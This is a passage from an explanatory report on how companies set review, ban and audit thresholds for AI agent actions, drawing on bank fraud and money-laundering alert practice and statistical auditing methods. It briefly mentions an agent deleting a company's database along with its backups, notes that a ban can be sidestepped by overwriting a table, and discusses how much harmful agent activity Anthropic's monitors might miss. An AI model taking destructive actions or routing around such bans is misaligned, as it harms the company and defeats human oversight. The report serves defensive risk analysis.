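| Change of bank details | $125 | $25,000 |
| Deletion of a table | $100 | $100,000 |

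Bank changes have the higher average loss overall, but deletions are four times as costly in the worst cases. About half of the worst 0.1% of deletions are wrong, at $200,000 each. All of the worst 0.05% are wrong, so the average loss among them is $200,000. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* proves more generally that when the share of worst cases considered is no larger than the probability of the catastrophe, the average loss across those cases equals the catastrophic loss, whatever the ordinary losses are.

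The average of all losses above a threshold is sensitive to large losses but hard to estimate. If losses follow a Pareto distribution, the average of those above $1 million is $3 million at an exponent of 1.5 and $21 million at 1.05. At an exponent of 1 or below, both this average and the ordinary mean are infinite.

Under minimax, the company picks the choice whose worst outcome is least bad. Executing a bank change could cost $25,000, and so could approving one after an imperfect review, while refusing costs at most $50. The company would therefore refuse every bank change and, for the same reason, every refund and deletion, so it would have no use for the agent. Minimax makes sense for a few actions where nobody can estimate the probabilities and refusing costs little.

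A ban does the same for a chosen kind of action. Refusing without a review can have the lowest expected loss, as it did for bank changes when the clerks only read the emails. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, study agents that act on stored information, such as a customer's old address. They prove that as the harm from an error rises, the best choice can change from acting to checking, and then to refusing without a check. If the check is imperfect, there is a level of harm above which the agent should refuse even an action that has passed it.

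For the company's deletions, the two turning points depend on who does the review. The table assumes an error probability of 0.05%, a review cost of $5 and a loss of $10 for each good deletion the company refuses.

| Reviewer | Execute if the harm is | Review if the harm is | Refuse if the harm is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clerk who stops 60% of wrong deletions and 6% of good ones | Below $18,700 | $18,700 to $22,000 | Above $22,000 |
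| Engineer who stops 99% of wrong deletions and no good ones | Below $10,100 | $10,100 to $1 million | Above $1 million |

At a harm of $200,000, deletions should still wait for the engineer, and the company should ban them if only the clerk is available. A ban, like Claude Code's "ask" rules, can miss other ways to get the same result, such as overwriting a table with blank rows.

### Making the loss smaller

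Backups, spending caps and delays reduce L, so they help even when the company knows neither the error probability nor the exponent. As calculated earlier, a backup that always worked and cut a $200,000 loss to $2,000 would make reviewing deletions unnecessary. If the backup failed 5% of the time, the average harm would be $11,900, and a perfect $5 review would still be worth its cost.

The company can stop reviewing only if the backup fails less than about 4% of the time. To show that, it would need about 75 successful test restores in a row. It also has to keep its backups where the agent can't reach them. PocketOS lost its backups along with its database, and in the case Antipov describes, the surviving copies were incomplete.

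A spending cap works in the same way for payments. The company could limit payments to any newly changed bank account to a total of $1,000 for the first month. A thief who forged a change could then steal at most $1,000 before the supplier had time to complain about missing payments. The cap must apply to the total because a thief could otherwise collect the same sum in 25 payments. Genuine suppliers would sometimes have to wait for the rest of their money.

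Delaying an irreversible action keeps it reversible for a while. When the agent deletes a table, the system could hide it for 30 days before erasing it. If a program that needs the table runs during that time, it will fail, and an engineer can restore the table in minutes. The delay has to be long enough for someone to notice the mistake. Thirty days would be enough for a table used in a monthly report, but not for one used only by a program that runs once a year at tax time.

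### Requiring two tests

Wang and colleagues combine an average with a cap. Their October 2026 rule lets an agent act only if both of these are true:

- the expected loss is no more than the cost of refusing, and no more than a set limit δ
- the chance of a loss above δ is no more than a second limit, ε

If either test fails, the agent refuses, unless a further check is worth doing. After each check, the system updates the probabilities and applies the tests again.

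Suppose the company sets δ at $10,000 and ε at 0.01%, and the agent wants to delete a table that would cost $300 to keep.

| Action | Expected loss | Cost of refusing | Chance of losing over $10,000 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary refund | $0.80 | $4.90 | 0 | Passes both tests |
| Refund flagged by the scoring model | $8 | $4 | 0 | Fails on expected loss |
| Deletion, no review | $100 | $300 | 0.05% | Fails on the chance of a large loss |
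| Same deletion, approved by the engineer | $1 | $300 | 0.0005% | Passes both tests |

If the company considered only expected loss, it would execute the deletion without review rather than refuse it. The second test prevents this. The clerk's approval would not be enough, because she misses 40% of wrong deletions, which would leave about a 0.02% chance of a large loss.

In simulated tasks such as sending messages and changing phone settings, where much of the stored information was deliberately out of date, an agent that always acted caused harm in 67% of cases. The gate allowed an action in only 44% of cases but let no harmful action through. Counting harm from the agent's misunderstandings of the task, which the gate was not designed to catch, 7% of runs still caused harm. In a second environment, the gate let harmful actions through in 7.9% of cases, compared with 19% for an agent that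 always acted.

These rates cover only the harms that the simulators measured. Wang and colleagues acknowledge leaving out damage to reputation, delayed effects and later harm to people, which are often irreversible. The second test also requires estimating a small probability, for which the company has little data.

### The price hidden in a hard rule

A critic could object that caps and bans, like any other threshold, imply a price for the harm they prevent. If the company bans deletions, it gives up about $20,000 in benefits from 2,000 deletions to prevent one mistake, so the ban is worthwhile only if a wrong deletion costs at least $20,000.

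The objection is correct, and it is most serious for rules that ignore the value of the action. When the company refuses the unreviewed deletion in the table, it gives up $300 to avoid a 0.05% chance of harm. That is worthwhile only if the harm would be at least $600,000, three times the company's own estimate. If the deletion would save $3,000, the harm would have to be at least $6 million. This is Nordhaus's complaint about the asteroid on a smaller scale, since a rule with no exceptions doesn't limit what the company might pay to follow it.

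The company may still have good reason not to go back to the average. With an exponent near 1, an average harm of $600,000 is about as defensible as $200,000, and using a higher figure may be a reasonable way to protect against an error in the estimate. A fixed rule is also harder to dispute than an estimate, because a manager in a hurry can always claim that the chance of a mistake is 0.001% this time, and nobody could prove her wrong before the deletion runs.

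The company should calculate the implied price of a mistake when it writes the rule, and name someone who can grant an exception if following the rule becomes too expensive. It should repeat the calculation when the agent changes. If a new version made one mistake in 20,000 deletions instead of one in 2,000, the implied price would rise to about $200,000, and the ban would cost as much as it saved, even by the company's original estimate of the harm.

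## How banks set alert thresholds for fraud and money laundering

Banks were deciding which transactions a person should review long before companies had AI agents. A score or a fixed rule raises an alert, an investigator decides what to do about it, and the number of investigators limits how many alerts the bank can review. Banks run separate systems for card fraud and money laundering (disguising the proceeds of crime as legitimate money). The fraud system comes close to an expected-loss model. In the laundering system, hardly anyone can say how much harm a missed case does, so banks set the threshold largely out of fear of a penalty.

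### Card fraud and the size of the payment

The amount of a card payment is a rough estimate of the harm it would do if fraudulent. Alejandro Correa Bahnsen and colleagues built a cost table on this idea, and *Ensemble of Example-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Decision Trees* (2015) applies it to 236,735 payments from a large European card processor. In it, a missed fraud costs the amount of the payment, and an alert costs a fixed sum for the investigation, whether or not the payment was fraudulent.

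The bank should therefore investigate when the chance of fraud multiplied by the payment amount exceeds the cost of investigating. This is the c/L rule with the payment amount as the harm. If an investigation costs $5, the threshold probability of fraud is 10% for a $50 payment, 1% for a $500 payment and 0.1% for a $5,000 payment.

Bahnsen's threshold has no minimum like the 2% in Elkan's illustration, because when an investigator finds nothing wrong, the payment goes through and the bank keeps its fee. But his table doesn't account for customers who get tired of waiting and pay with another bank's card.

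*Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (2020) gives a formula for comparing such policies:

savings = (loss with no model − cost with the model) / loss with no model

Suppose a bank handles 1,000 payments of $50, of which 4% are fraudulent, and 100 payments of $2,000, of which 1% are fraudulent. Each investigation costs $5. With no model, the bank loses $4,000 to fraud. A fixed cut-off at a 2% probability of fraud would send all the small payments to investigators and none of the large ones. That costs $5,000 in investigations and $2,000 in missed fraud, so the savings are −75%. A threshold based on the amount would send only the large payments to investigators. That costs $500 in investigations and $2,000 in missed fraud, so the savings are 37.5%.

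The gain was smaller on real payments. *Cost Sensitive Credit Card Fraud Detection using Bayes Minimum Risk*, by Bahnsen and colleagues, reports costs up to 23% lower than those of the leading algorithms of the time, though some of that reduction may come from differences between the algorithms other than the threshold. The method is now easy to try with scikit-learn, a free software library. Its manual page *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* includes a card-fraud example in which the cost depends on each payment's amount.

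*A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) warns that a system based only on the value of each payment may miss the early frauds on a stolen card. Suppose a thief tries the card on a $3 purchase before spending $2,000, and an investigation costs $5. The $3 alone could never justify the investigation. If the bank counts the $2,000 that would follow, it should investigate when the chance of fraud is above 0.25%.

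### Dividing alerts among unequal reviewers

Some investigators are more accurate than others, and the best ones can't read every alert. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method called DeCCaF for dividing the work. Most of its authors work at Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software.

DeCCaF has three parts. A classifier estimates the chance that a case is fraudulent. A second model, trained on past cases that were each seen by only one analyst, estimates the chance that each analyst would judge the case correctly. A solver then searches for the assignment of cases with the lowest expected cost of errors, given how many cases each analyst can take.

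They tested it on one million synthetic bank account applications. These were modelled on real applications, and 1.1% of them were fraudulent. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, then nine simulated analysts and the classifier each decided about a tenth of the alerts. In the main setting, a missed fraud counted as much as about 18 wrongly rejected applications. With the smaller number of alerts, the simulated analysts caught about 83% of the frauds they saw and wrongly rejected about 28% of the legitimate applications.

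The table gives the loss from errors per 100 alerts in that setting, counting a missed fraud as 1. The alert model flagged either 5% or 15% of legitimate applications.

| Who decides the alerts | 5% flagged | 15% flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody; the bank rejects every flagged application | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| The classifier alone | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Analysts and classifier, assigned at random | 4.0 | 3.5 |
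| Analysts and classifier, assigned by an earlier method | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| Analysts and classifier, assigned by DeCCaF | 3.4 | 3.19 |

Alves and colleagues report an average reduction of 8.4% in the cost of errors. DeCCaF was significantly better than the earlier method in five of the six combinations of alert rate and cost. In the sixth, where a missed fraud cost 88 times as much as a wrong rejection, it did no better than random assignment. At that cost ratio, its estimates of which analyst would be right were worse than guessing. No real analyst took part, so the study can't show how predictable real people's mistakes are.

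The company in the running example could apply the same principle to two clerks. Suppose the senior clerk catches 65% of forged bank changes and 90% of misdirected statements, while the junior clerk catches 60% and 40%. Each has time for one more review, and the expected losses are $125 for a bank change and $20 for a statement. If the senior clerk takes the bank change, the two reviews prevent an expected $89.25 of loss. If she takes the statement, they prevent $93, because her advantage over the junior clerk is worth more there.

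Such a system can make a good analyst look bad, because it may send her the hardest cases. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving every analyst some cases at random, so that a manager can compare their accuracy fairly and notice when it changes.

### Testing both sides of a money-laundering threshold

Banks look for money laundering with scenarios, which are rules that describe suspicious patterns. A scenario might raise an alert when a customer deposits more than $20,000 in cash in a week. An investigator either closes the alert or recommends filing a suspicious activity report. In the United States, the bank files this report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury.

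The size of a deposit doesn't show how much harm a missed case would do, so the bank can't use it to calculate the right threshold, but it can test the current one. Investigators review customers just above the threshold to see whether the alerts are worth reading, and a sample just below it to see what the scenario misses. In the following example, which uses invented figures, each investigation takes half an hour and costs $30.

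| Cash deposited in a week | Customers per month | Investigated | Worth reporting | Cost per report found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20,000 to $25,000 (above the line) | 200 | 200 | 20 | $300 |
| $15,000 to $20,000 (just below) | 300 | 50 | 6 | $250 |
| $10,000 to $15,000 (further below) | 500 | 50 | 0 | Probably over $500 |

The bank already pays $300 for each report it finds just above the threshold, so it should be willing to pay $250 for one just below. Lowering the threshold to $15,000 would add $9,000 of investigations and about 36 reports a month. With six cases in a sample of 50, the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 24%, so a careful bank would test more customers before lowering the threshold. The results for the lowest group don't justify lowering it further.

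Between 2009 and 2014, U.S. Bank capped its alerts at the number its staff could handle, according to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2018). When investigators tested transactions below the alert threshold, they regularly found that the bank should have reported more than 25% of them, and sometimes as many as 80%. Employees responsible for the program repeatedly asked for more staff and lower thresholds, but the bank instead stopped the tests and hid the caps from its regulator.

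The company also raises its threshold when its clerk runs short of time, which is acceptable in itself, but it uses the value of another hour of review to decide when to hire. U.S. Bank had evidence that another hour of review would find many reportable cases, and it stopped collecting that evidence. At a hypothetical cost of $30 per investigation, a group in which one case in four is reportable would yield one report for every $120 spent.

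Software can close too many alerts, just as a staffing cap can. Willkie's *OCC orders NY-based bank to improve AML compliance controls* (2026) describes an order against Community Federal Savings Bank by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator. According to the OCC, an automated system closed "a very high percentage" of the bank's alerts, including some that needed further review. The bank neither admitted nor denied this. Financial Services Perspectives (2026) adds that the bank had not tuned its thresholds to its payment-processing business, and advises banks to retest thresholds whenever they add products or customers.

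### How many alerts and reports lead anywhere

U.S. Bank later reviewed the six months before it began to fix its monitoring. This wider search produced 24,179 additional alerts and 2,121 suspicious activity reports, or about one report for every eleven alerts. That share is lower than the 25% to 80% in the bank's own tests, possibly because those tests covered activity closer to the alert threshold. The figures come from one bank more than a decade ago, and other banks' scenarios may produce a very different share.

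FinCEN (2026) counted 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025, or about 13,000 a day, up from 4.3 million in 2022. Its review doesn't give the number of alerts behind these reports or the share that led to a response from an investigator.

Its figures for the FBI give a rough idea of the share of reports that are useful. In fiscal 2025, about 20,100 reports named subjects of investigations in five FBI programs, including those for complex financial crime and international terrorism. That is 0.4% of all reports filed that year. The true share of useful reports must be higher, because the figure leaves out other agencies and any report that helps a case in a later year.

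Only 11.7% of the investigations opened by the Internal Revenue Service's criminal investigators in fiscal 2025 began with a filing from a bank or other business, usually a suspicious activity report. Yet the investigators searched these filings in 94% of their cases. They seem to use the reports mostly to look up people they already suspect, so a report may be useful even if it doesn't prompt an investigation. In a FinCEN survey of about 1,400 users, 91% called the data from these filings valuable, although FinCEN cautions that low response rates may limit the conclusions that can be drawn.

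### Fear of a penalty

Cardholders usually notice payments they didn't make and ask for their money back, so the bank learns about most of the frauds it missed and the exact loss from each. A launderer doesn't complain, and the bank may have earned fees from moving his money, so it may never find out that it closed an alert by mistake. The bank can't observe how often it misses laundering or how much harm the laundering does to other people, but it can read about the penalties that other banks pay.

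Paul, Weiss' *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018) reports total penalties of $613 million for U.S. Bank and its parent company. If the bank missed reports at the same rate for five years, it missed about 21,000, and the penalties were roughly $29,000 per missed report. If a bank used this figure as the harm from missing a report, and each investigation cost $30, it would investigate any alert with more than about a 0.1% chance of being reportable. If regulators caught only one such bank in ten, the threshold would still be only about 1%.

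These figures overstate what a bank would pay for an honest mistake, because the authorities also punished U.S. Bank for concealing its caps on alerts and for failing to report Scott Tucker, a customer who ran an illegal lending business. But compliance officers have their own reasons to be cautious. FinCEN personally penalized Michael LaFontaine, a U.S. Bank official, after subordinates and regulators had warned him about capping alerts. By comparison, an unnecessary alert would have taken an employee half an hour to review.

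In October 2026, the US Treasury announced more than $1.21 billion in penalties against Bank of America, according to *Treasury Hits Bank of America With $1.21 Billion in AML and Sanctions* (2026). The bank had failed to report more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions on time. Two years earlier, OCC (2024) had faulted the bank for the thresholds it used to decide which alerts to investigate, and for assigning too few resources to those investigations.

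The same fear affects the decision to file a report. A bank loses little more than staff time by filing a needless report, while a missing one might contribute to an enormous penalty. Most of the harm from over-reporting falls on the investigators who have to search through the reports. The bank doesn't pay for their time, so if it minimizes only its own expected loss, it will file too many reports.

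### What the new rules change

US regulators have begun to reduce this pressure. In October 2025, they told banks that no rule requires them to document a decision not to file a report. If a bank still documents one, NCUA (2025), the credit union regulator, expects that a short statement will usually be enough. Mondaq reports that Treasury Undersecretary Hurley had acknowledged complaints about the "increasingly onerous" records banks felt they had to keep. FinCEN (2025) quotes him as wanting to "de-prioritize low-value activity".

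On April 7, 2026, FinCEN proposed new rules for banks' anti-money-laundering programs, replacing a proposal from July 2024 (BDO, 2026). The Federal Reserve published a similar proposal in July. Banks would have to direct more of their resources to riskier customers and activities, and regulators would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures over isolated ones (Morrison Foerster, *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly*, 2026). Both were still proposals in late October.

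Some invented figures show why the second change could matter much more. Suppose writing a report takes an hour, at $60, and explaining a decision not to file takes 20 minutes, at $20, so the bank saves $40 by not filing. If it puts the expected penalty for a missed report at $29,000, it will file whenever the chance that the activity is reportable is above 0.14%. Dropping the explanation raises that threshold only to 0.21%. If regulators also stopped punishing isolated mistakes and the expected penalty fell to $290, the threshold would rise to about 21%. This calculation describes only the bank's incentive. The law still requires it to report suspicious activity, even when a report costs more than it seems to be worth.

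Regulators have also made it easier to find out whether an alert is justified. In September 2026, they confirmed that a bank may ask a customer about the purpose of a payment or the source of the money, as long as it doesn't reveal that it has filed a report. The answer may be a lie, but the bank can check it against other records, which makes it more useful than reviewing the same transaction again.

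FinCEN varies one of its reporting thresholds by location. Businesses that transmit or exchange money in parts of the southwest border region must report cash transactions between $1,000 and $10,000. When FinCEN renewed this requirement in September 2026, it stopped applying it to the California and Arizona counties it had covered. In Texas and New Mexico, it now applies only in certain zip codes instead of entire counties. These changes reduce reports from places where the risk doesn't justify them.

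In the European Union, a regulation adopted in 2024 will replace many national anti-money-laundering rules from July 2027, and a new authority, AMLA, began work in Frankfurt in 2025. Common rules should make it easier for a bank to use the same scenarios in several countries. Banks will still have an incentive to over-report, because missing a case is riskier for them than filing a needless report.

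US banks also face conflicting pressures. *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* (Appel, 2026) reports that the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards, and two other bodies concluded in December 2026 that the country falls short in fighting money laundering. Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026) describes reports that federal prosecutors have demanded the names of people whose accounts banks closed, and the banks' reasons. If banks come to expect penalties for closing accounts wrongly, they will have to count the cost of false rejections, which a policy focused on missed reports leaves out.

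### What a company with agents can borrow

A company can use amount-based thresholds wherever an agent moves money. It already knows the size of each refund, so it can review an $800 refund at a much lower error probability than a $40 one. The method fails for actions that have no amount, such as deletions and changes of bank details. A change of bank details, like the thief's $3 purchase, does its harm through the payments that follow, and the company has to estimate those separately.

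Below-the-line tests work for AI agent actions with little change. Every month, the company should review a few refunds that its scoring model ranks just below the flagged ones, even though each review costs more than it saves on average. If the error rate in that group rose from 4% to more than 12.5%, a $5 review of every refund in it could pay for itself. The company should test an automated check similarly, by having a person read some of the requests that the check approves.

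Recorded reasons are also useful if they are short. When a clerk approves a change to a supplier's bank details, she can write "called the number on file, supplier confirmed". A manager can then tell whether she made the call or only read the email. The company should also record why it set each threshold where it did. At U.S. Bank, an employee left the staffing limits out of meeting minutes so that the regulator wouldn't see them.

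Banks have far more data than the company does. Every card payment in Bahnsen's data had the same 27 attributes, including a label showing whether it was fraudulent. Agent commands may have little in common with one another, and a small change in wording can turn a harmless deletion into a disastrous one. DeCCaF learned from about 2,900 past decisions by each analyst. If two clerks shared the company's 40 bank changes a month, each would need 12 years to make that many decisions. The company will have to rely on broad categories and on tests with planted forgeries.

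Banks can also recover some stolen money. FinCEN runs a program that helps victims of online fraud by contacting financial authorities abroad. In fiscal 2025, victims reported losses of $362.6 million to the program, and FinCEN's partners froze half of that. Victims got back about 26% of the total, close to the quarter that the company expects to recover after a forged bank change. Freezing an account can't restore a wrongly deleted table, so a fast response helps only if the company still has a copy.

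The company's refunds resemble card payments but are harder to learn from, because a customer who receives a $40 refund he wasn't owed has no reason to tell anyone. The company can discover most of these mistakes only by checking refunds that nobody has complained about. By contrast, if the agent changes a supplier's bank details because of a forged email, the supplier will eventually ask where its money is.

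## Auditing a random sample of the actions nobody reviewed

An audit estimates how many of the unreviewed actions were wrong by carefully checking a random sample of them after they ran. Suppose a clerk reviews the 50 refunds a month that the scoring model flags. The audit would sample from the other 950, which nobody reviews.

Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would miss his hearing only if the judge releases him. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls advising a small-loans company that had repayment records only for the applicants its loan officers had approved.

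The company has an advantage over the lender because an auditor can look up an unreviewed refund and work out whether the customer was owed the money, while nobody can observe repayments on a loan that was never made. The company loses this advantage only for actions that reviewers reject. For those actions, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives a range of possible values, and needs added assumptions about which cases go unobserved to get a single figure.

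Suppose the clerk judges all 50 flagged refunds correctly and finds 10 wrong ones. Another 10 are among the 950 that nobody checked.

| Calculation | Error rate |
| --- | --- |
| Mistakes found, divided by refunds checked | 10/50 = 20% |
| Mistakes found, divided by all refunds | 10/1,000 = 1% |
| All mistakes, divided by all refunds (the true rate) | 20/1,000 = 2% |
| Unseen mistakes, divided by unreviewed refunds | 10/950 = 1.05% |

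If the company used 20% as p for every refund, it would review all 1,000 and lose about $4,200 a month. The 1% figure is too low because it counts every unreviewed refund as correct.

*Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the last row:

error rate among unreviewed actions = p × (1 − R) / (1 − b)

b is the share of actions reviewed, and R is the share of wrong actions reviewed. For the refunds, the formula gives 2% × 0.5/0.95, or 1.05%. But the company can't calculate R without knowing how many wrong actions it didn't review.

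The error can also grow without anyone noticing. If a new scam caused 30 more wrong refunds a month, all of a type that the scoring model rates as safe, the error rate among unreviewed refunds would rise from about 1% to 4%, but the clerk would still find 10 mistakes in 50 reviewed refunds.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap on a far larger scale. Automated monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 records of internal agent activity a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of the flagged ones. Reviewers can't learn how much harmful activity the monitors miss from those 50 records, because the monitors flagged all of them.

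### How to run an audit

The company should first write down what counts as an error. Its harm figure of $40 assumes that the whole refund is lost, so a refund that was one dollar too high shouldn't count. A refund to a customer who lied convincingly should count, because the company lost the whole amount. The auditor should also note whether the records available at the time would have exposed the lie, because if they wouldn't have, a clerk who reviewed the refund beforehand would have approved it too.

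Next, a computer draws the sample from the complete log of auto-approved refunds, giving each one the same chance of being picked. It should do this after the refunds have gone out, so that nobody can take extra care with the ones that will be audited.

Refunds from the same agent session tend to be right or wrong together, so auditing a few whole sessions tells a company less than the number of refunds suggests. If the agent misreads the returns policy once, it may get twenty refunds wrong. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports a similar problem in a study of frames taken from broadcasts. When the calculation treated frames from the same broadcast as independent, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 25% to 54% of the time. A company that audits whole sessions should therefore calculate its uncertainty from the number of sessions,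 not the number of refunds.

The auditor then checks each refund more thoroughly than a clerk at an approval gate could, perhaps taking ten minutes instead of four, and doesn't see the scoring model's rating or any earlier verdict. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, used a protocol that a company could copy. Two people judged each action without consulting each other, based on the information and policy the agent had at the time. They answered "Unsure" when they couldn't tell from the record. Their answers matched on all 60 questions, although these covered only ten conversations. The company can calculate its error rate twice, counting unsure cases first as errors and then as correct, to see how much they affect the result.

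Suppose the auditor checks 200 of the unreviewed refunds and finds 2 wrong. The estimated error rate is 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.1% to 3.6%. Even the top of the interval is well below the 12.5% threshold, so the company can keep auto-approving these refunds. To update p for refunds as a whole, the company adds the estimated 9.5 mistakes among the 950 unreviewed refunds to the 10 that the clerk found, which gives 19.5 mistakes in 1,000 refunds, or 1.95%.

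### How many audits are enough

For a random sample, the number of audits needed to estimate an error rate p to within a margin w, with 95% confidence, is roughly

n = 3.84 × p(1 − p) / w²

Estimating a rate of 1% to within one percentage point takes about 380 audits. Halving the margin takes four times as many.

If the auditor finds no errors, the formula misleadingly gives a margin of zero, so the company can use the 3/n limit again. This limit comes from setting the chance of seeing no errors in n audits, (1 − p)ⁿ, to 5% and solving for p. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon with 100 operations without complications can say only that the complication rate is probably below 3%. If people at Anthropic read 50 unflagged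 records drawn at random and found nothing harmful, the harmful share could still be as high as 6%.

Deletions would need even more clean audits than bank changes to bring 3/n down to the review threshold.

| Action | Threshold (c/L) | Clean audits needed | Time to collect them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refund | 12.5% | 24 | Less than a day |
| Change of bank details | 0.02% | 15,000 | 31 years |
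| Deletion of a table | 0.0025% | 120,000 | 2,500 years |

These numbers are optimistic because they assume that the auditor finds no errors. If the auditor found one wrong bank change, the company would need about 23,700 audits instead of 15,000. An agent with a true error rate of 0.01%, half the threshold, would have about a 22% chance of making 15,000 changes without a mistake.

Audits alone therefore can't show that review is unnecessary for the actions that could do the most harm. The company would have to audit every bank change for decades to learn whether these changes need review, and with the same effort it could review each one before any money moves.

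The company has two possible ways around this, and neither helps much. One is to count its existing beliefs about the agent as evidence, an approach that *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) examines for cases with no observed events. But a year of clean bank changes would supply only 480 of the 15,000 observations, so 97% of the evidence would be the company's prior opinion.

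The company could also test the agent under conditions that make failures more common, then adjust the result. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) does this for models that write code. Using only 1,024 labelled runs, its estimates follow direct counts down to a few failures in 100,000. Some estimates were still far too low, and others were far too high because a single rare failure dominated the result. The method measures how often a model fails on a fixed set of tasks, so it can't show how often thieves will send the company forged emails or how good the forgeries will be.

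### Sampling the riskier actions more heavily

When errors are rare, most of the actions audited in a uniform random sample turn out to be correct. The company can learn more from 200 audits by oversampling refunds that are more likely to be wrong.

Its scoring model puts 800 of the 950 unreviewed refunds in the safest group and 150 in a middle group. Suppose the company audits 125 of the 800 and 75 of the 150, and finds one error in the safest group and three in the middle group. Dividing 4 by 200 gives 2%, which is too high because the sample contains too many risky refunds. The company corrects for this by weighting each error by the inverse of π, the chance that its refund had of being drawn:

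estimated error rate = (sum of 1/π over the errors found) / (number of unreviewed refunds)

A refund in the safest group had a 125/800 chance of being audited, so each error found there counts as 6.4 errors. A refund in the middle group had a 1/2 chance, so each error found there counts as 2. The estimated error rate is (6.4 + 2 + 2 + 2)/950, or 1.3%.

If the true error rates in the two groups are 0.5% and 4%, this plan makes 200 audits as informative as about 254 drawn evenly. The gain is modest because the scoring model has already sent the most suspicious refunds to the clerk, and the remaining refunds are harder to sort.

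In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) got much larger gains by dividing cases into groups and favoring riskier cases within each group. On a private data set of 342,035 cases, of which 0.44% were errors, 500 labels chosen this way were as useful as about 3,200 drawn at random. With 2,500 labels, the method was about 4.5 times as efficient as random sampling. But a poor risk score can cancel the benefit. On a small breast-cancer data set, favoring risky cases without dividing them into groups did slightly worse than drawing at random.

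Rare errors that look safe are the main danger. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested several methods of estimating the fraud rate in 142,404 card payments, of which 223 were fraudulent. With labels for 2.5% of the payments, the 95% intervals from the three methods that let a model guide the sampling contained the true rate only 63% to 82% of the time, compared with 92% for even sampling.

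Wu and colleagues suspect that the model's confident mistakes made this worse. It had given 39 of the frauds less than a 1% chance of being fraudulent, so the guided methods seldom drew them. A sample that misses all such cases gives an estimate that is too low and an interval that is too narrow. The problem arose even though the methods spread half of their sampling evenly over all payments, so giving every case some chance of selection isn't enough when errors are this rare. For anything as rare as a forged bank change, the company should draw its sample evenly and accept the wide interval.

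### Combining a few audits with many model labels

A language model can label all 950 refunds for very little money, but its labels may be wrong in a consistent direction. Prediction-powered inference, a method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, uses the audited refunds to measure that bias and subtract it:

estimate = (share the model calls wrong among unaudited refunds) − (share it calls wrong among audited refunds − share the auditors call wrong)

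Suppose the company audits 200 refunds at random. The auditors find 3 wrong (1.5%), while the model flags 9 of the same 200 as wrong (4.5%), so it overstates the error rate by 3 percentage points. Among the 750 unaudited refunds, the model flags 30 as wrong (4%). The estimated error rate is therefore 4% − 3% = 1%.

This can be less accurate than ignoring the model. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the variance of each method, which the company can use to calculate the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. The table assumes a true error rate of 1% and a model that flags 80% of wrong refunds and 3% of correct ones.

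| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 200 audits alone | 1.5% | 0.70 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.0% | 1.42 points |
| PPI++ | 1.4% | 0.66 points |

The basic method does badly because the model's false alarms outnumber the real errors, and the method has to estimate the false-alarm rate from only 200 audits. PPI++, a later version, starts from the auditors' 1.5% and applies only part of the model's correction. The fraction it applies depends on how closely the model's labels match the auditors', and here it is about 17%.

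With this model, 200 audits are as useful as about 229 without it. Anthropic's automated check, measured on other material, detected 83% of errors and had a false alarm rate of 0.4%. A model with those rates on refunds would make the 200 audits as useful as about 357. When errors are rare, fewer false alarms help much more than a slightly higher detection rate.

Published results look better partly because they come from data in which errors are common. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) presents GLIDE, a free software library for these methods, and tests it on 568 conversations, about half of which experts had marked as risky. By itself, the model judge overstated the risky share by 13 percentage points. With the correction, 100 expert labels gave an estimate as precise as 143 to 157 expert labels would have given alone. Merad and colleagues advise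 at least 50 human labels in each group for the standard intervals to be reliable, so a company with few audits shouldn't divide its actions into many groups.

Two 2026 papers extend the method further. In *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026) divide one budget among human labels and several models that differ in price and accuracy. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of human labels needed, which reduce to the ordinary sample-size formulas if the model's labels carry no information.

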